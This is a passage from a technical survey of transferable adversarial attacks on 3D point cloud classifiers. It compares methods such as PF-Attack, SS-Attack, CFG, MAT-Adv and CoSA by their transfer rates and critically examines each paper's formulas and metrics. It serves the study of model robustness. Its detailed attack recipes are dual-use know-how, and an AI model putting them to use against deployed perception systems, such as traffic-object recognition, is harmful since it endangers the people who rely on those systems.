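The surrogate and victim usually share a training recipe. The AOF paper also used an ordinary DGCNN surrogate to attack victims trained with random scaling, rotation, shifting, point removal and noise. On PointNet++, transfer rates fell by a relative 51% for AOF and 69% for AdvPC, which would reduce their usual rates of 69.6% and 60.0% to about 34% and 19%. AOF still transferred better, but an attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained should expect much lower rates than the headline figures.

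### PF-Attack: making each half work alone

*Generating Transferable 3D Adversarial Point Cloud via Random Perturbation Factorization* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes PF-Attack, which randomly splits the perturbation into two parts at every step. Each of the 3,072 coordinate changes is assigned to either part with equal probability. The attack then sums the losses for the whole perturbation and for each part alone.

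This could help because, under the linear approximation, half of the coordinate changes reduce the surrogate's margin by about half as much as all of them. If each half crosses the surrogate's boundary alone, the whole perturbation goes about twice as far as needed, so it may also cross the boundary of a victim where that boundary lies farther away. The attack also can't rely on a few coordinates, because a split may separate them.

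He and colleagues first tested the idea on 250 successful GeoA³ clouds. With a cap of 0.18, either half alone still fooled PointNet on 84% to 85% of them.

The published loss does not match this reasoning. The attack minimises the squared difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the true-class probability. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.9 and the true class 0.1, the loss is 0.64, and the attack can reduce it by making the two probabilities more equal, which pulls the cloud back towards the boundary. A separate classification loss still pushes the whole cloud away from the true class, but nothing in the formula pushes the halves away from it once they cross the boundary. Either the code differs from the formula or the explanation is incomplete.

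PF-Attack's gain over AdvPC also depends heavily on the victim. With PointNet as the surrogate and a cap of 0.18, PF-Attack fooled single-scale PointNet++ on 61.5% of clouds, compared with 27.6% for AdvPC. When the victim was DGCNN, the rates were only 24.8% and 22.4%. With multi-scale PointNet++ as the surrogate and DGCNN as the victim, PF-Attack did worse than AdvPC, at 24.3% against 39.6%. He and colleagues report averages over all twelve transfers of 40.2% for PF-Attack and 30.8% for AdvPC, both of which include clouds the victims misclassify without an attack. *Generating Transferable Traffic Object Adversarial 3D Point Clouds via Momentum-based Decompose Perturbation* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar decomposition with momentum to attack clouds of traffic objects.

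### SS-Attack: random scaling and shearing

*Improving transferability of 3D adversarial attacks with scale and shear transformations* treats the attack as a kind of training. Developers train a classifier on randomly altered data so that it doesn't memorise particular examples, and SS-Attack likewise feeds the surrogate randomly altered versions of the adversarial cloud.

At each step, the attack scales the cloud, shears it or leaves it unchanged. Scaling multiplies each axis by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Shearing adds a multiple of one coordinate, between -0.15 and 0.15, to another, which makes an upright object lean. Four classifiers kept most of their accuracy on 500 unattacked clouds transformed within these ranges, so the surrogate's gradient should still be meaningful.

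Most versions of the attack alter the cloud in 70% of steps. According to the paper's formula, 49% of steps scale it and 21% shear it, but the text describes the split the other way round.

#### One scaling update

The toy surrogate from the section on white-box attacks scores each point as 2x + y and outputs the maximum. Suppose the victim scores points as x + 2y, and the attacker wants to lower both maxima. The random draw halves x and multiplies y by 1.4.

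| Point | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's score after scaling | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = (1, 0, 0) | **2.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c = (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | **1.4** | **2.0** |
| d = (0.7, 0.4, 0) | 1.8 | 1.26 | 1.5 |

Without scaling, the surrogate's maximum comes from b. A signed step of 0.1 moves b to (0.9, −0.1, 0), but the victim's maximum comes from c, so it stays at 2.0.

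With scaling, the surrogate's maximum comes from c. By the chain rule, the gradient at c is the surrogate's gradient, (2, 1, 0), multiplied by the scale factors, which gives (1, 1.4, 0). The attacker applies the step to the unscaled cloud, moving c to (−0.1, 0.9, 0), and the victim's maximum drops to 1.7.

Scaling the cloud has the same effect as replacing the surrogate with one that scores x + 1.4y, which is closer to the victim's x + 2y. Factors of 1.4 and 0.5 would have given 2.8x + 0.5y, which is farther from it. Attackers don't know which draws are useful, so they try many. The useful step also left the surrogate's own maximum at 2.0, so the attack makes slower progress on the surrogate.

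#### How much the transformations add

The table shows transfer from PointNet to DGCNN with and without SS-Attack.

| Base attack | Alone | With scaling and shearing |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| KNN | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| AdvPC | 14.6% | 16.5% |
| AOF | 28.7% | 30.0% |

Scaling and shearing roughly doubled the low success rates but added less than two percentage points to those of AdvPC and AOF. These two attacks already avoid relying on some features specific to the surrogate, so the transformations may have less dependence to remove.

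Part of the gain may come from the SS versions dropping the binary search that 3D-Adv uses to find the smallest successful change, rather than from the transformations. The SS-Attack paper's pictures show more disturbed surfaces for the SS version of 3D-Adv, and altering the cloud in only 10% of steps already improved KNN's transfer greatly. Running the base attacks without binary search and without transformations would show how much each change contributes.

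### The Imperceptible Transfer Attack: learning the worst transformation

Instead of drawing T at random, Liu and Hu (2021), in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, train it to undo the attack. Their T is a small network of linear layers. In each of ten rounds, the attacker

1. takes 500 steps to find a perturbation that fools the surrogate both with and without T;
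2. makes 50 updates to T so that the surrogate classifies the transformed adversarial cloud correctly, while T still leaves the original recognisable and moves the points as little as possible.

The attacker then fixes T and runs a final attack of 500 steps through it. A cloud that survives the most damaging transformation T has been trained to produce should also survive milder ones. Training T takes ten times as many attack steps as the final attack.

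The attack moves each point only along its normal, by at most 0.02. This makes the surface bulge or shrink slightly without scattering the points.

Liu and Hu compared the learned transformation with random ones. The whole-cloud version shifts, rotates, shears and jitters all points together, while the point-by-point version gives each point its own small transformation.

| Transformation | PointNet to PointNet++ | PointNet to DGCNN | DGCNN to PointNet |
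|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 4.4% | 18.7% |
| Random, whole cloud | 31.3% | 20.0% | 36.9% |
| Random, point by point | 38.4% | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Learned | 54.6% | 42.2% | 67.1% |

The direction and cap stay the same here, so the gain is easier to attribute to the transformations than in the SS-Attack tests. Moving points along their normals matters less than the learned transformation. With that transformation added, 3D-Adv reached 35.8% when transferred from PointNet to DGCNN, and GeoA³ reached 40.8%, close to the full attack's 42.2%.

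The rates are high for such small movements. From DGCNN to PointNet, the attack reached 67.1% with a limit of 0.02, whereas CoSA reached 39.7% in later tests with a limit nine times as large. Liu and Hu's attacks aim for a chosen class, but they do not say whether the victim had to predict that class for an attack to count as a success. Presumably any wrong label counted, since targeted transfer is otherwise rare. If another team reproduced the results under a common definition of success, they would show that attacks can transfer well without large changes to the point cloud.

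### SAAO: mixing in other classes

SAAO, from Hu and colleagues, adapts Admix, an image attack that blends a faint copy of another class's image into the input before computing the gradient. Averaging coordinates row by row would damage a point cloud, so SAAO blends graph Fourier coefficients, as *3DHacker* does.

The blend keeps 90% of the adversarial cloud's 32 lowest-frequency coefficients and 25% of the rest. A cloud of another class supplies the remainder, and further weights set the strength of the mixture. The attack then lowers the surrogate's confidence in the original label on these blends and averages the gradients. The blends lie in different directions from the original, so their average gradient should depend less on any one part of the surrogate's boundary. As with *3DHacker*, the blends may be closer to structured noise than to intermediate shapes.

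SAAO also chooses which clouds to mix in. A path is the line from the attacked cloud to a cloud of another class. SAAO tries many paths for a few steps and keeps the nine whose averaged gradients align most closely with the surrogate's gradient on the unmixed cloud. It uses 20 blends for each of these paths, or about 180 gradients per step in total.

This selection rule selects paths that agree with the surrogate's gradient, which is surprising in a method meant to reduce dependence on the surrogate. It may help by discarding blends too distorted to give a useful gradient. Selecting nine paths at random instead would test whether the rule matters.

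#### The comparison on DGCNN

Hu and colleagues compare SAAO with earlier attacks in one table. The success rates below are for transfer from PointNet to DGCNN, and the distortions are for adversarial point clouds generated on PointNet.

| Attack | Success on DGCNN | Hausdorff | Chamfer | ℓ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 3.8% | 0.0105 | 0.0003 | 0.30 |
| AdvPC | 14.6% | 0.0343 | 0.0528 | 0.43 |
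| SS-Attack | 30.0% | 0.0129 | 0.0028 | 0.29 |
| SAAO without path selection | 45.9% | 0.0032 | 0.0015 | 0.16 |
| SAAO, full version | 64.3% | 0.0028 | 0.0009 | 0.16 |

SS-Attack's 30.0% is the rate for AOF with scaling and shearing added. AOF alone reached 28.7%, so most of the increase from AdvPC's 14.6% comes from AOF.

The first three success rates match those in the SS-Attack paper, so they probably come from there and not from new runs. That paper follows AOF's set-up, which suggests that changes to the point cloud were capped at 0.18. Hu and colleagues also clip SAAO's changes but don't state the cap, so the 64.3% may have been measured under a different one.

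The distortions come from a different source. Those for 3D-Adv match Liu and Hu's, which are for a version that adds points. The 3.8% is for a version that shifts points, so the row combines two attacks. Hu and colleagues' distortions for FGSM, 3D-Adv and GeoA³ on PointConv also match Liu and Hu's figures for Point Transformer, except for one digit.

SAAO distorts point clouds very little. Its ℓ₂ distance of 0.16 is a root-mean-square shift of about 0.005 per point. The largest shift can't be smaller than that, so the Hausdorff distance of 0.0028 is probably squared, which would put the farthest point about 0.05 away. By ℓ₂ distance, SAAO changes the cloud half as much as 3D-Adv, and it transfers 17 times as often. Among the attacks that Tang and colleagues tested, better transfer usually came with more distortion, so this result needs an independent test with a stated limit on distortion.

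### Later results for the same attacks

Tang and colleagues tested AdvPC, AOF and PF-Attack in 2026, but not SS-Attack, the Imperceptible Transfer Attack or SAAO. Their success rates for attacks transferred from PointNet to DGCNN are the same as those in the original papers. Their 22.4% for AdvPC is higher than the 14.6% in SAAO's table mainly because it includes point clouds that DGCNN misclassifies even without an attack.

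Tests on PCT and PointMamba provide newer evidence. The table shows Tang and colleagues' rates with a cap of 0.18, averaged over all twelve ordered pairs of different models among PointNet, DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba.

| Attack | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 3.0% | 13.6% |
| KNN | 16.3% | 48.9% |
| AdvPC | 22.5% | 41.3% |
| AOF | 29.7% | 41.6% |
| PF-Attack | 30.8% | 51.9% |

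On ModelNet40, all three transfer attacks beat 3D-Adv and KNN on average. With PCT as the surrogate, however, KNN beat AOF on both PointNet (16.6% against 9.8%) and DGCNN (31.6% against 24.5%).

On scanned objects, KNN beat AdvPC and AOF on average, although it was not designed to transfer between models. The differences were largest on PointNet. With DGCNN as the surrogate, KNN fooled PointNet on 40.9% of scans, compared with 18.5% for AdvPC and 17.5% for AOF. KNN may do better because it moves some points farther than the other two, at least on ModelNet40. The gains from AdvPC and AOF on clean CAD models therefore do not necessarily carry over to scans.

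### Choosing the victim's wrong answer

These methods help much less when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The AOF paper ran targeted attacks on DGCNN and tested the resulting clouds on PointNet++. After AOF, PointNet++ classified 13.6% of clouds correctly, but it gave the chosen label to just 3.3%. The KNN attack did slightly better, with 4.1%.

Scaling and shearing barely changed this. In the SS-Attack paper, they raised KNN's targeted success from PointNet to DGCNN from 1.18% to 1.34%.

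### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker with several surrogates can average their losses:

(1/K) · [ L(f₁(P′)) + … + L(f_K(P′)) ]

A perturbation that exploits a quirk of one model then gains little, because the other models do not share it.

The linear approximation gives an idea of the possible benefit. Suppose all gradients have the same length, and the cosine between any two models' gradients, including the victim's, is c. The cosine between the average surrogate gradient and the victim's gradient is then

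c · √K / √(1 + (K − 1) · c)

The table uses c = 0.2 and a victim whose boundary is 0.3 away, as in the earlier example.

| Surrogates | Cosine with the victim | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Four surrogates would reduce the necessary change by more than a third, and each further model would add less.

Transforming copies of one surrogate takes less computation than training several models, but the copies probably resemble each other more than separately trained models do. Suppose the copies' gradients have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with the victim's. Averaging the gradients of even an unlimited number of copies would then raise the cosine with the victim's to only 0.26, the same as using two separate surrogates. These values are invented, but the limit exists whenever the copies share the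 surrogate's quirks.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called OPS. Ideally, the attacker would average the loss over all possible victim models. Since that is impossible, OPS samples "neighbours" of the surrogate by applying random transformations and random noise to its input. The point cloud version mainly uses rigid movements, such as rotations.

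Their argument for this is weaker than it looks because they measure the distance between two models by the difference in average loss. By that measure, any two accurate classifiers are close, however different their gradients are. Closeness in this sense does not show that a transformed surrogate's gradients resemble the victim's.

OPS can also require a lot of computation. Its largest image test used 10 steps with 30 noise samples and 30 transformations, or 9,010 gradients per image. Ten steps on four real surrogates would take 40 gradients. Training the surrogates requires more computation at the start, but the attacker can reuse them for every cloud. Guo and colleagues also built 3DTAB, a benchmark for transfer attacks on point clouds, which could be used to compare the two approaches under the same conditions.

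The surrogates may not need different architectures. Xiang and colleagues' shifted clouds rarely transferred even between PointNets with different starting weights, so retraining one network a few times from new starting weights might give the attacker a useful set of surrogates. Every attack from AdvPC to SAAO computed its clouds on one surrogate at a time, so none used such a set.

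## Targeting structure that classifiers share

AOF perturbs an object's overall shape because every classifier relies on it. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 have more specific targets. CFG weakens the features that contribute most to the surrogate's prediction, MAT-Adv deforms the object's skeleton, and CoSA alters typical shapes of the object's class. All three still use the surrogate's gradient, so they transfer only if other classifiers depend on the same features or shapes.

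### CFG: weakening important features

Pang and colleagues marked the 200 highest-scoring points on each classifier's saliency map and found them in similar places across classifiers, such as the nose, wings and tail of an airplane. They show this only in pictures, but it agrees with the overlap Huang and colleagues measured between models' most sensitive points.

CFG, short for Critical Feature Guidance, applies the same idea to features. Let Aₖ(P′) be the features that the surrogate's k-th layer computes for the adversarial cloud, and let G hold the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to each feature. CFG adds the term

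L_CFG = Σ G ⊙ Aₖ(P′)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Suppose a layer outputs (4, 1, 2) for a chair, and the gradient of the chair score is (0.5, 0, −0.25). The term is then 2 + 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Lowering the first feature to 2 and raising the third to 4 reduces it to 0. Changing the second feature has no effect, so the attack leaves it alone.

The full attack minimises

−L_cls(f(P′), y) + α · L_CFG + β · Chamfer(P, P′), subject to ‖P − P′‖∞ ≤ ε

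with α = 0.8 and β = 10. It starts by adding a little random noise to the cloud, then repeats three steps 200 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and update the displacements Δ with a step size of 0.01.
2. Keep only the part of each point's displacement along its surface normal n, which is ⟨Δ, n⟩ n.
3. Shorten this part to ε if it is longer.

The second step is the opposite of SI-Adv's projection, which removes movement along the normal.

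#### Why attack a middle layer

CFG's extra term has the same form as an earlier loss for images. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, computed the gradient before the attack and kept it fixed. With G fixed, the true class's score is approximately

score(P′) ≈ score(P) + Σ G ⊙ (Aₖ(P′) − Aₖ(P))

Only Aₖ(P′) changes during the attack, so minimising the extra term lowers this approximation of the score. The approximation replaces every layer above the k-th with a fixed set of weights, so the attack can't exploit irregularities in those layers, which may be specific to the surrogate. The same argument applies to CFG if it also keeps G fixed.

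With DGCNN as the surrogate, CFG transferred best when it attacked the second of four convolutional layers. Pang and colleagues explain that the first layer does not yet capture the features that identify a class, while later layers are specific to the model. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for image classifiers, where attacking middle layers also worked best.

A single gradient can still contain a lot of noise from the surrogate. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient over 30 copies of each image, each with a random 30% of its pixels removed. Their attack transferred much better than one that used the intact image's gradient. The description of CFG doesn't include such averaging, but an attacker could easily add it by averaging G over copies of a cloud with random points removed. *FAGA* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also attacks intermediate features, but it accumulates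 gradients over the steps of the attack.

#### Transfer to older and newer classifiers

The table compares CFG with PF-Attack on ModelNet40, under a cap of 0.18. The last six victim classifiers are newer designs, including PointCNN (a convolutional network) and Point-PN (a lightweight network with few learned layers).

| Victim | CFG from PointNet | PF-Attack from PointNet | CFG from DGCNN | PF-Attack from DGCNN |
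|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | – | 29.3% | 21.3% |
| PointNet++, multi-scale | 72.6% | 49.6% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| PointNet++, single-scale | 80.6% | 61.5% | 88.9% | 74.8% |
| DGCNN | 39.3% | 24.8% | – | – |
| PointConv | 68.1% | 50.3% | 70.1% | 62.4% |
| PointCNN | 32.7% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| CurveNet | 29.2% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 23.6% |
| PCT | 30.4% | 23.4% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Point Transformer | 65.6% | 49.9% | 75.5% | 61.7% |
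| Point-PN | 42.5% | 26.1% | 48.4% | 34.9% |

CFG averaged 53.1% over all twelve transfers between the four older models, about 13 points more than PF-Attack. But AdvPC did better than CFG from multi-scale PointNet++ to DGCNN, reaching 39.6% compared with 25.3%.

The newer victim models vary widely in how well they resist transferred attacks. CFG fooled Point Transformer about twice as often as PCT, though both use attention. The type of architecture is therefore a poor guide to a model's resistance.

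CFG also led on scanned objects. On ScanObjectNN, its clouds made using PointNet fooled DGCNN 58.3% of the time and PCT 63.6%, compared with 40.3% and 45.6% for PF-Attack.

For the four older victims, the PF-Attack rates come from the original paper, which counts clouds that the victim misclassifies even without an attack as successes. One weak version of Pang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of only 0.2% on DGCNN, far below that model's ordinary error rate, so they probably excluded such clouds from their own runs. If so, the table understates CFG's advantage on these victims.

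#### What the feature term contributes

Pang and colleagues removed terms from the attack's objective and repeated the attack, generating the adversarial examples on PointNet. Every version still succeeded against PointNet itself 100% of the time.

| Terms in the objective | PointNet++, multi-scale | PointNet++, single-scale | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 13.2% | 14.9% | 0.2% |
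| Classification and Chamfer | 11.6% | 15.8% | 2.4% |
| Classification and features | 72.8% | 81.6% | 37.5% |
| All three | 72.6% | 80.6% | 39.3% |

Almost all of the transfer comes from the feature term. Moving points along their normals alone does not seem to be enough, since the other versions presumably did this too. Liu and Hu's attack likewise transferred poorly to DGCNN without its transformations.

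It is less clear whether the feature term finds a better direction or only makes the attack move the points further. The classification-only attack may have made much smaller changes, because even random movements that used most of the budget would probably have made DGCNN misclassify more than 0.2% of the clouds. Reporting each version's distortion, or comparing the two at equal distortion, would settle this.

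Varying α from 0.2 to 1.0 had little effect on transfer. Testing the attack with the feature term but no classification term would show whether it needs the surrogate's final output.

The Chamfer term reduced the reported Chamfer distance from 0.40 to 0.32, but the units are doubtful. CFG's reported Hausdorff distance is 0.36 and its ℓ₂ distance is 0.22. The Hausdorff distance can't exceed the largest shift of any point, which can't exceed the ℓ₂ distance of the whole cloud, so the two figures must use different scales or definitions. Nampoothiry and colleagues compare CFG's Chamfer distance of 0.32 with Topo-ADV's 0.0024 and conclude that Topo-ADV preserves the surface much better, but this comparison is unreliable unless both figures use the same definition.

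### MAT-Adv: deforming the skeleton

A shape's medial axis consists of the centres of the largest spheres that fit inside the shape. The centres and radii of these spheres together describe the whole shape. In a round table leg, for example, the centres form a straight line down the middle, and the spheres all have the same radius. Increasing the radii thickens the leg, and moving the centres bends it. Either change moves many surface points together, whereas an ordinary attack can move each point separately.

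*Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* introduced MAT-Adv, which uses a neural network to approximate this description with 128 spheres. The encoder first selects a subset of points pᵢ and computes a feature vector fᵢ for each. It then predicts a weight wᵢⱼ for every selected point i and sphere j, with the weights for each sphere adding up to 1. The sphere's centre, features and radius are

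cⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ pᵢ, zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ fᵢ, rⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance from point i to the nearest centre. If a sphere gives equal weight to two points on opposite sides of a table leg, at x = −0.05 and x = 0.05, its centre is at x = 0 and its radius is 0.05.

The decoder samples eight points from each sphere, 1,024 in total. It then uses the features of nearby spheres to move the samples towards the object's surface.

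The attack perturbs the centres, radii and features, written together as Θ, by minimising

L_mis(f, Dec(Θ + Δ), y) + λ₁ · Chamfer(P, Dec(Θ + Δ)) + λ₂ · D_L(Δ)

where D_L(Δ) penalises large changes to Θ. In each step, MAT-Adv also switches off the changes to a random half of the spheres. Like PF-Attack's random splits, this discourages solutions that work only if every part of the perturbation is present.

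An autoencoder could cause errors simply by rebuilding the cloud badly. The paper tested this by having four classifiers label clouds rebuilt from unperturbed spheres. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, so poor reconstruction can explain only a small part of MAT-Adv's success.

#### Transfer from DGCNN

The paper reports attacks on DGCNN using ShapeNet Part, a dataset with 16 object categories, and tests the resulting point clouds on four newer classifiers. One of them, Mamba3D, is a state space model like PointMamba. The success rates count only clouds that the victim classified correctly before the attack. The table also gives the best result among AdvPC, AOF and PF-Attack.

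| Victim | MAT-Adv, cap 0.18 | Best earlier attack, cap 0.18 | MAT-Adv, cap 0.45 | Best earlier attack, cap 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurveNet | 15.8% | 12.7% (AdvPC) | 24.7% | 29.5% (PF-Attack) |
| PCT | 21.8% | 12.5% (AdvPC) | 29.5% | 27.6% (PF-Attack) |
| Point Transformer | 16.4% | 15.9% (AdvPC) | 23.6% | 34.2% (PF-Attack) |
| Mamba3D | 60.1% | 52.2% (AdvPC) | 72.9% | 59.1% (AdvPC) |

With a cap of 0.18, MAT-Adv had the highest rate on all four victims, although it led by only half a percentage point on Point Transformer. With a cap of 0.45, PF-Attack did better on CurveNet and Point Transformer. MAT-Adv improved at the looser cap partly because the paper also reduced both penalty weights to a tenth of their earlier values.

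#### How much depends on the skeleton

MAT-Adv transferred well only when it perturbed both the spheres and their features. The features are learned numbers without a fixed geometric meaning, and the decoder uses them to place the final points. Deforming the skeleton therefore cannot by itself explain why the attack transferred well.

Switching off half of the changes in each step had a smaller but consistent effect. For clouds made on PointNet with a cap of 0.18, it raised transfer to DGCNN from 25.2% to 29.0%. The largest gain was on PointConv with a cap of 0.45, where the rate rose from 20.9% to 40.8%.

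Tang and colleagues later tested MAT-Adv on ModelNet40. Adversarial clouds made on PointNet fooled DGCNN 30.2% of the time, PCT 28.7% and PointMamba 35.2%. AOF's rates were almost the same, at 29.4%, 25.7% and 36.5%, so targeting the skeleton seems to offer little advantage over targeting low frequencies on these clean shapes.

The results on scans are inconsistent. For transfer from DGCNN to PointNet on ScanObjectNN, the MAT-Adv paper reports 22.7%, but Tang and colleagues report 50.3%. Counting PointNet's ordinary mistakes could explain the gap, but Tang and colleagues' figure for 3D-Adv on the same transfer, 4.3%, is too low to include those mistakes. The two tests may have used different versions of the dataset, or PointNet models that differed in robustness.

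The MAT-Adv paper acknowledges that the medial axis is also hard to estimate reliably for thin parts and complicated shapes. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) also moves points jointly, but by deforming a cage around the object.

Attacking a meaningful property of the shape does not guarantee good transfer, since Topo-ADV, which targets topology, transferred only about as well as AdvPC.

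### CoSA: perturbing class prototypes

Tang and colleagues describe CoSA (Compact Subspace Attack) as a search in a small space of meaningful changes. An autoencoder first converts each cloud into a latent code z of 384 numbers. For each class, CoSA then groups the codes of known examples into five clusters and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. For chairs, the five prototypes might correspond to typical armchairs, stools and office chairs.

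The prototypes of class y form the columns of a matrix D_y. CoSA approximates the object's code as a mixture of them, with weights

α* = argmin_α ‖z − D_y α‖² + 0.1 · ‖α‖₁

The second term encourages weights of zero, so the object uses only a few prototypes. A chair might become 0.7 of one prototype plus 0.3 of another. CoSA computes the weights once and keeps them fixed.

It then perturbs the prototypes instead of the weights:

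z′ = (D_y + UΓ) α*

Here U has three columns, each a direction in the latent space, and Γ is a 3 × 5 table that sets how far each prototype moves in each direction. The decoder turns z′ into an adversarial cloud. CoSA chooses U and Γ to minimise

L_mis(f, Dec(z′), y) + L_per(P, Dec(z′)) + 0.0001 · ‖Γ‖_* + 0.001 · ‖UᵀU − I‖²_F

L_per is the usual distortion penalty. The third term, the nuclear norm, favours changes that the prototypes share, and the last term keeps the three directions nearly perpendicular. After the final step, the attack clips the decoded cloud to the perturbation budget.

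The budget limits how far each point can move, so clipping requires matching each decoded point to a point in the original cloud. Decoders do not necessarily return points in the input order, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how they match them. Clipping may also produce a cloud that no longer corresponds exactly to z′, so the final cloud may lie outside the intended subspace.

#### Results

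With PointNet as the surrogate and a cap of 0.18 on ModelNet40, CoSA fooled PointNet itself on 97.7% of clouds. Its transfer rates were still much lower, at 55.1% on DGCNN, 48.8% on PCT and 62.7% on PointMamba.

The table shows transfer rates from Tang and colleagues' tests, averaged over all twelve pairs of different models, with the same cap. It includes *ShapeAdv* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier attack that adds adversarial noise to an autoencoder's latent code without using prototypes.

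| Attack | What it perturbs | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeAdv | Latent code | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| MAT-Adv | Medial spheres and their features | 29.7% | 50.4% |
| CFG | Points, guided by important features | 36.5% | 59.9% |
| CoSA | Class prototypes | 51.0% | 68.7% |

CoSA leads CFG by an average of 14 points on ModelNet40, or 10 points when PointMamba is excluded as a surrogate. CFG transferred very poorly from PointMamba, possibly because it attacked an unsuitable layer, since the choice of layer affects transfer.

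Some of the CFG figures may also come from a different experiment, because the rates Tang and colleagues give for CFG from PointNet to DGCNN and PCT exactly match Pang and colleagues' results under both caps. Pang and colleagues did not test PointMamba, so the comparison on that model avoids this problem. CFG reached 50.8% there, 12 points less than CoSA.

#### Where the gain comes from

Tang and colleagues removed the prototypes and the restriction to a few directions, separately and together. All versions used PointNet as the surrogate and a cap of 0.18.

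| Version | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT | PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained latent attack | 92.7% | 27.4% | 18.5% | 23.6% |
| Few directions only | 96.1% | 32.2% | 23.8% | 25.2% |
| Prototypes only | 95.3% | 52.3% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Both | 97.7% | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% |

CoSA improves average transfer by 32 points, and its prototypes alone provide 29 of them. The unconstrained version performs about as well as ShapeAdv, which also searches the latent space freely, so using an autoencoder does not by itself explain CoSA's success.

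The restriction to three directions may contribute little because, for a single cloud, it does not rule out any latent code. The perturbation UΓα* is one vector of 384 numbers. To produce any vector v, the attacker can point the first column of U along v, set the first row of Γ to

‖v‖ · α*ᵀ / ‖α*‖²

and set the other rows to zero. Even one direction would be enough, because the attack can choose that direction freely. The restriction would have a real effect if many clouds had to share the same U, but CoSA appears to optimise U for each cloud separately.

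Tang and colleagues found that transfer improved as they increased the number of directions from one to three, then levelled off. Since one direction can reach every code, the improvement must come from the way the optimiser searches or from the penalties.

Similarly, nothing in the formula keeps U within the space that the prototypes span, so the attack can leave it. Using prototypes moves the start of the search from the object's own code z to the mixture D_yα*, which omits some of the object's individual detail. This is probably their main effect.

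Five prototypes worked better than three, but adding more did not help and sometimes reduced transfer slightly. A larger set can reproduce more of an object's detail, so this result fits the idea that leaving out detail helps. Replacing the autoencoder with PointFlow lowered average transfer only from 55.5% to 53.1%, so the gain does not depend on a particular autoencoder.

### Shared weaknesses or less typical shapes

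Tang and colleagues argue that perturbing prototypes changes structure that different classifiers rely on. Alternatively, CoSA may make the object a less typical member of its class. A chair that has become partly stool-like might fool several classifiers because its correct label is no longer clear, even if they share no weakness. In AdvPC, a perturbed toilet looked like a chair after passing through an autoencoder, which shows that small changes can push a shape in this direction.

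Naderi and Bajić note that ShapeAdv can produce clouds that are close to the original in latent space but look very different as sets of points. CoSA limits this difference with its distortion penalty and its cap. The objects in Tang and colleagues' pictures are recognisable, but the team did not ask people to label the altered clouds.

A stronger distortion penalty makes CoSA's attacks transfer less well to other classifiers but hardly affects their success on PointNet, the surrogate, so fooling the other classifiers takes more deformation. This would be expected if the attack worked by making shapes less typical, but also if the classifiers shared a weakness and some had decision boundaries farther from the original cloud.

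Two other results suggest that less typical shapes are not the whole explanation. AOF transfers much less well than CoSA at almost the same Chamfer distance. PCT, one of the victim models, also labelled about half of CoSA's objects correctly, but the victims should have misclassified most of them if most were no longer recognisable as their original class.

The prototypes may cause some of the errors, because reducing an object to a mixture of five prototypes could produce a cloud that some classifiers mislabel even before the attack changes it. The MAT-Adv paper tested its own reconstructions for this problem, but Tang and colleagues do not report the equivalent test for CoSA. That test would only require decoding D_yα* and giving the result to each classifier. A second control could add random latent changes of the same size as CoSA's. If these fooled the victim classifiers nearly as often,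 the surrogate's gradient would contribute little to transfer.

The classifiers may also share training data. CoSA needs the object's label and labelled examples to build its prototypes, while CFG needs only the surrogate and the object's label. If the prototypes come from the victims' training set, they may capture patterns specific to that dataset. An attacker without access to it would have to build prototypes from another collection of shapes, and CoSA might then transfer less well.

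Checking which clouds fool several victim classifiers would help distinguish these explanations. If CoSA's successes on DGCNN, PCT and PointMamba were independent, about 17% of clouds would fool all three. A much higher share would mean success depends strongly on the particular cloud. People could then label those clouds to show whether the classifiers are making the same mistake or the objects no longer clearly belong to their original class.

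## Attacks built from shape data rather than a classifier

CFG, MAT-Adv and CoSA follow the gradient of a surrogate classifier. Three other attacks use shape data to decide how to change a cloud. One deletes points whose geometry suggests they matter, and two push the cloud towards shapes of another class. An attack that doesn't use a classifier cannot overfit to one, so in principle it should work equally well on any victim.

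### Predicting which points matter

Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022), in *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, start from a white-box attack that deletes the points with the highest saliency,

sᵢ = −rᵢ^(1+γ) · ∂L/∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the distance of point i from the cloud's centre, L is the classifier's loss and γ is a constant. A point scores highly if moving it towards the centre, which has much the same effect as deleting it, would raise the loss.

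Computing saliency requires the classifier's gradient. Naderi and colleagues try to predict saliency from fourteen geometric features of each point, most of which compare the point with its nearest neighbours.

| Features | What they measure |
|---|---|
| 1 | Distance from the point to the weighted average of its neighbours |
| 2–4 | Coordinates of that average |
| 5–7 | Weighted differences between the point's coordinates and its neighbours' |
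| 8–9 | Feature 1 averaged over the neighbours, and its difference from theirs |
| 10 | Distance from the centre of the cloud |
| 11 | Number of points within 0.1 |
| 12–14 | Distance between the point and its position in a smoothed cloud, with the same two comparisons |

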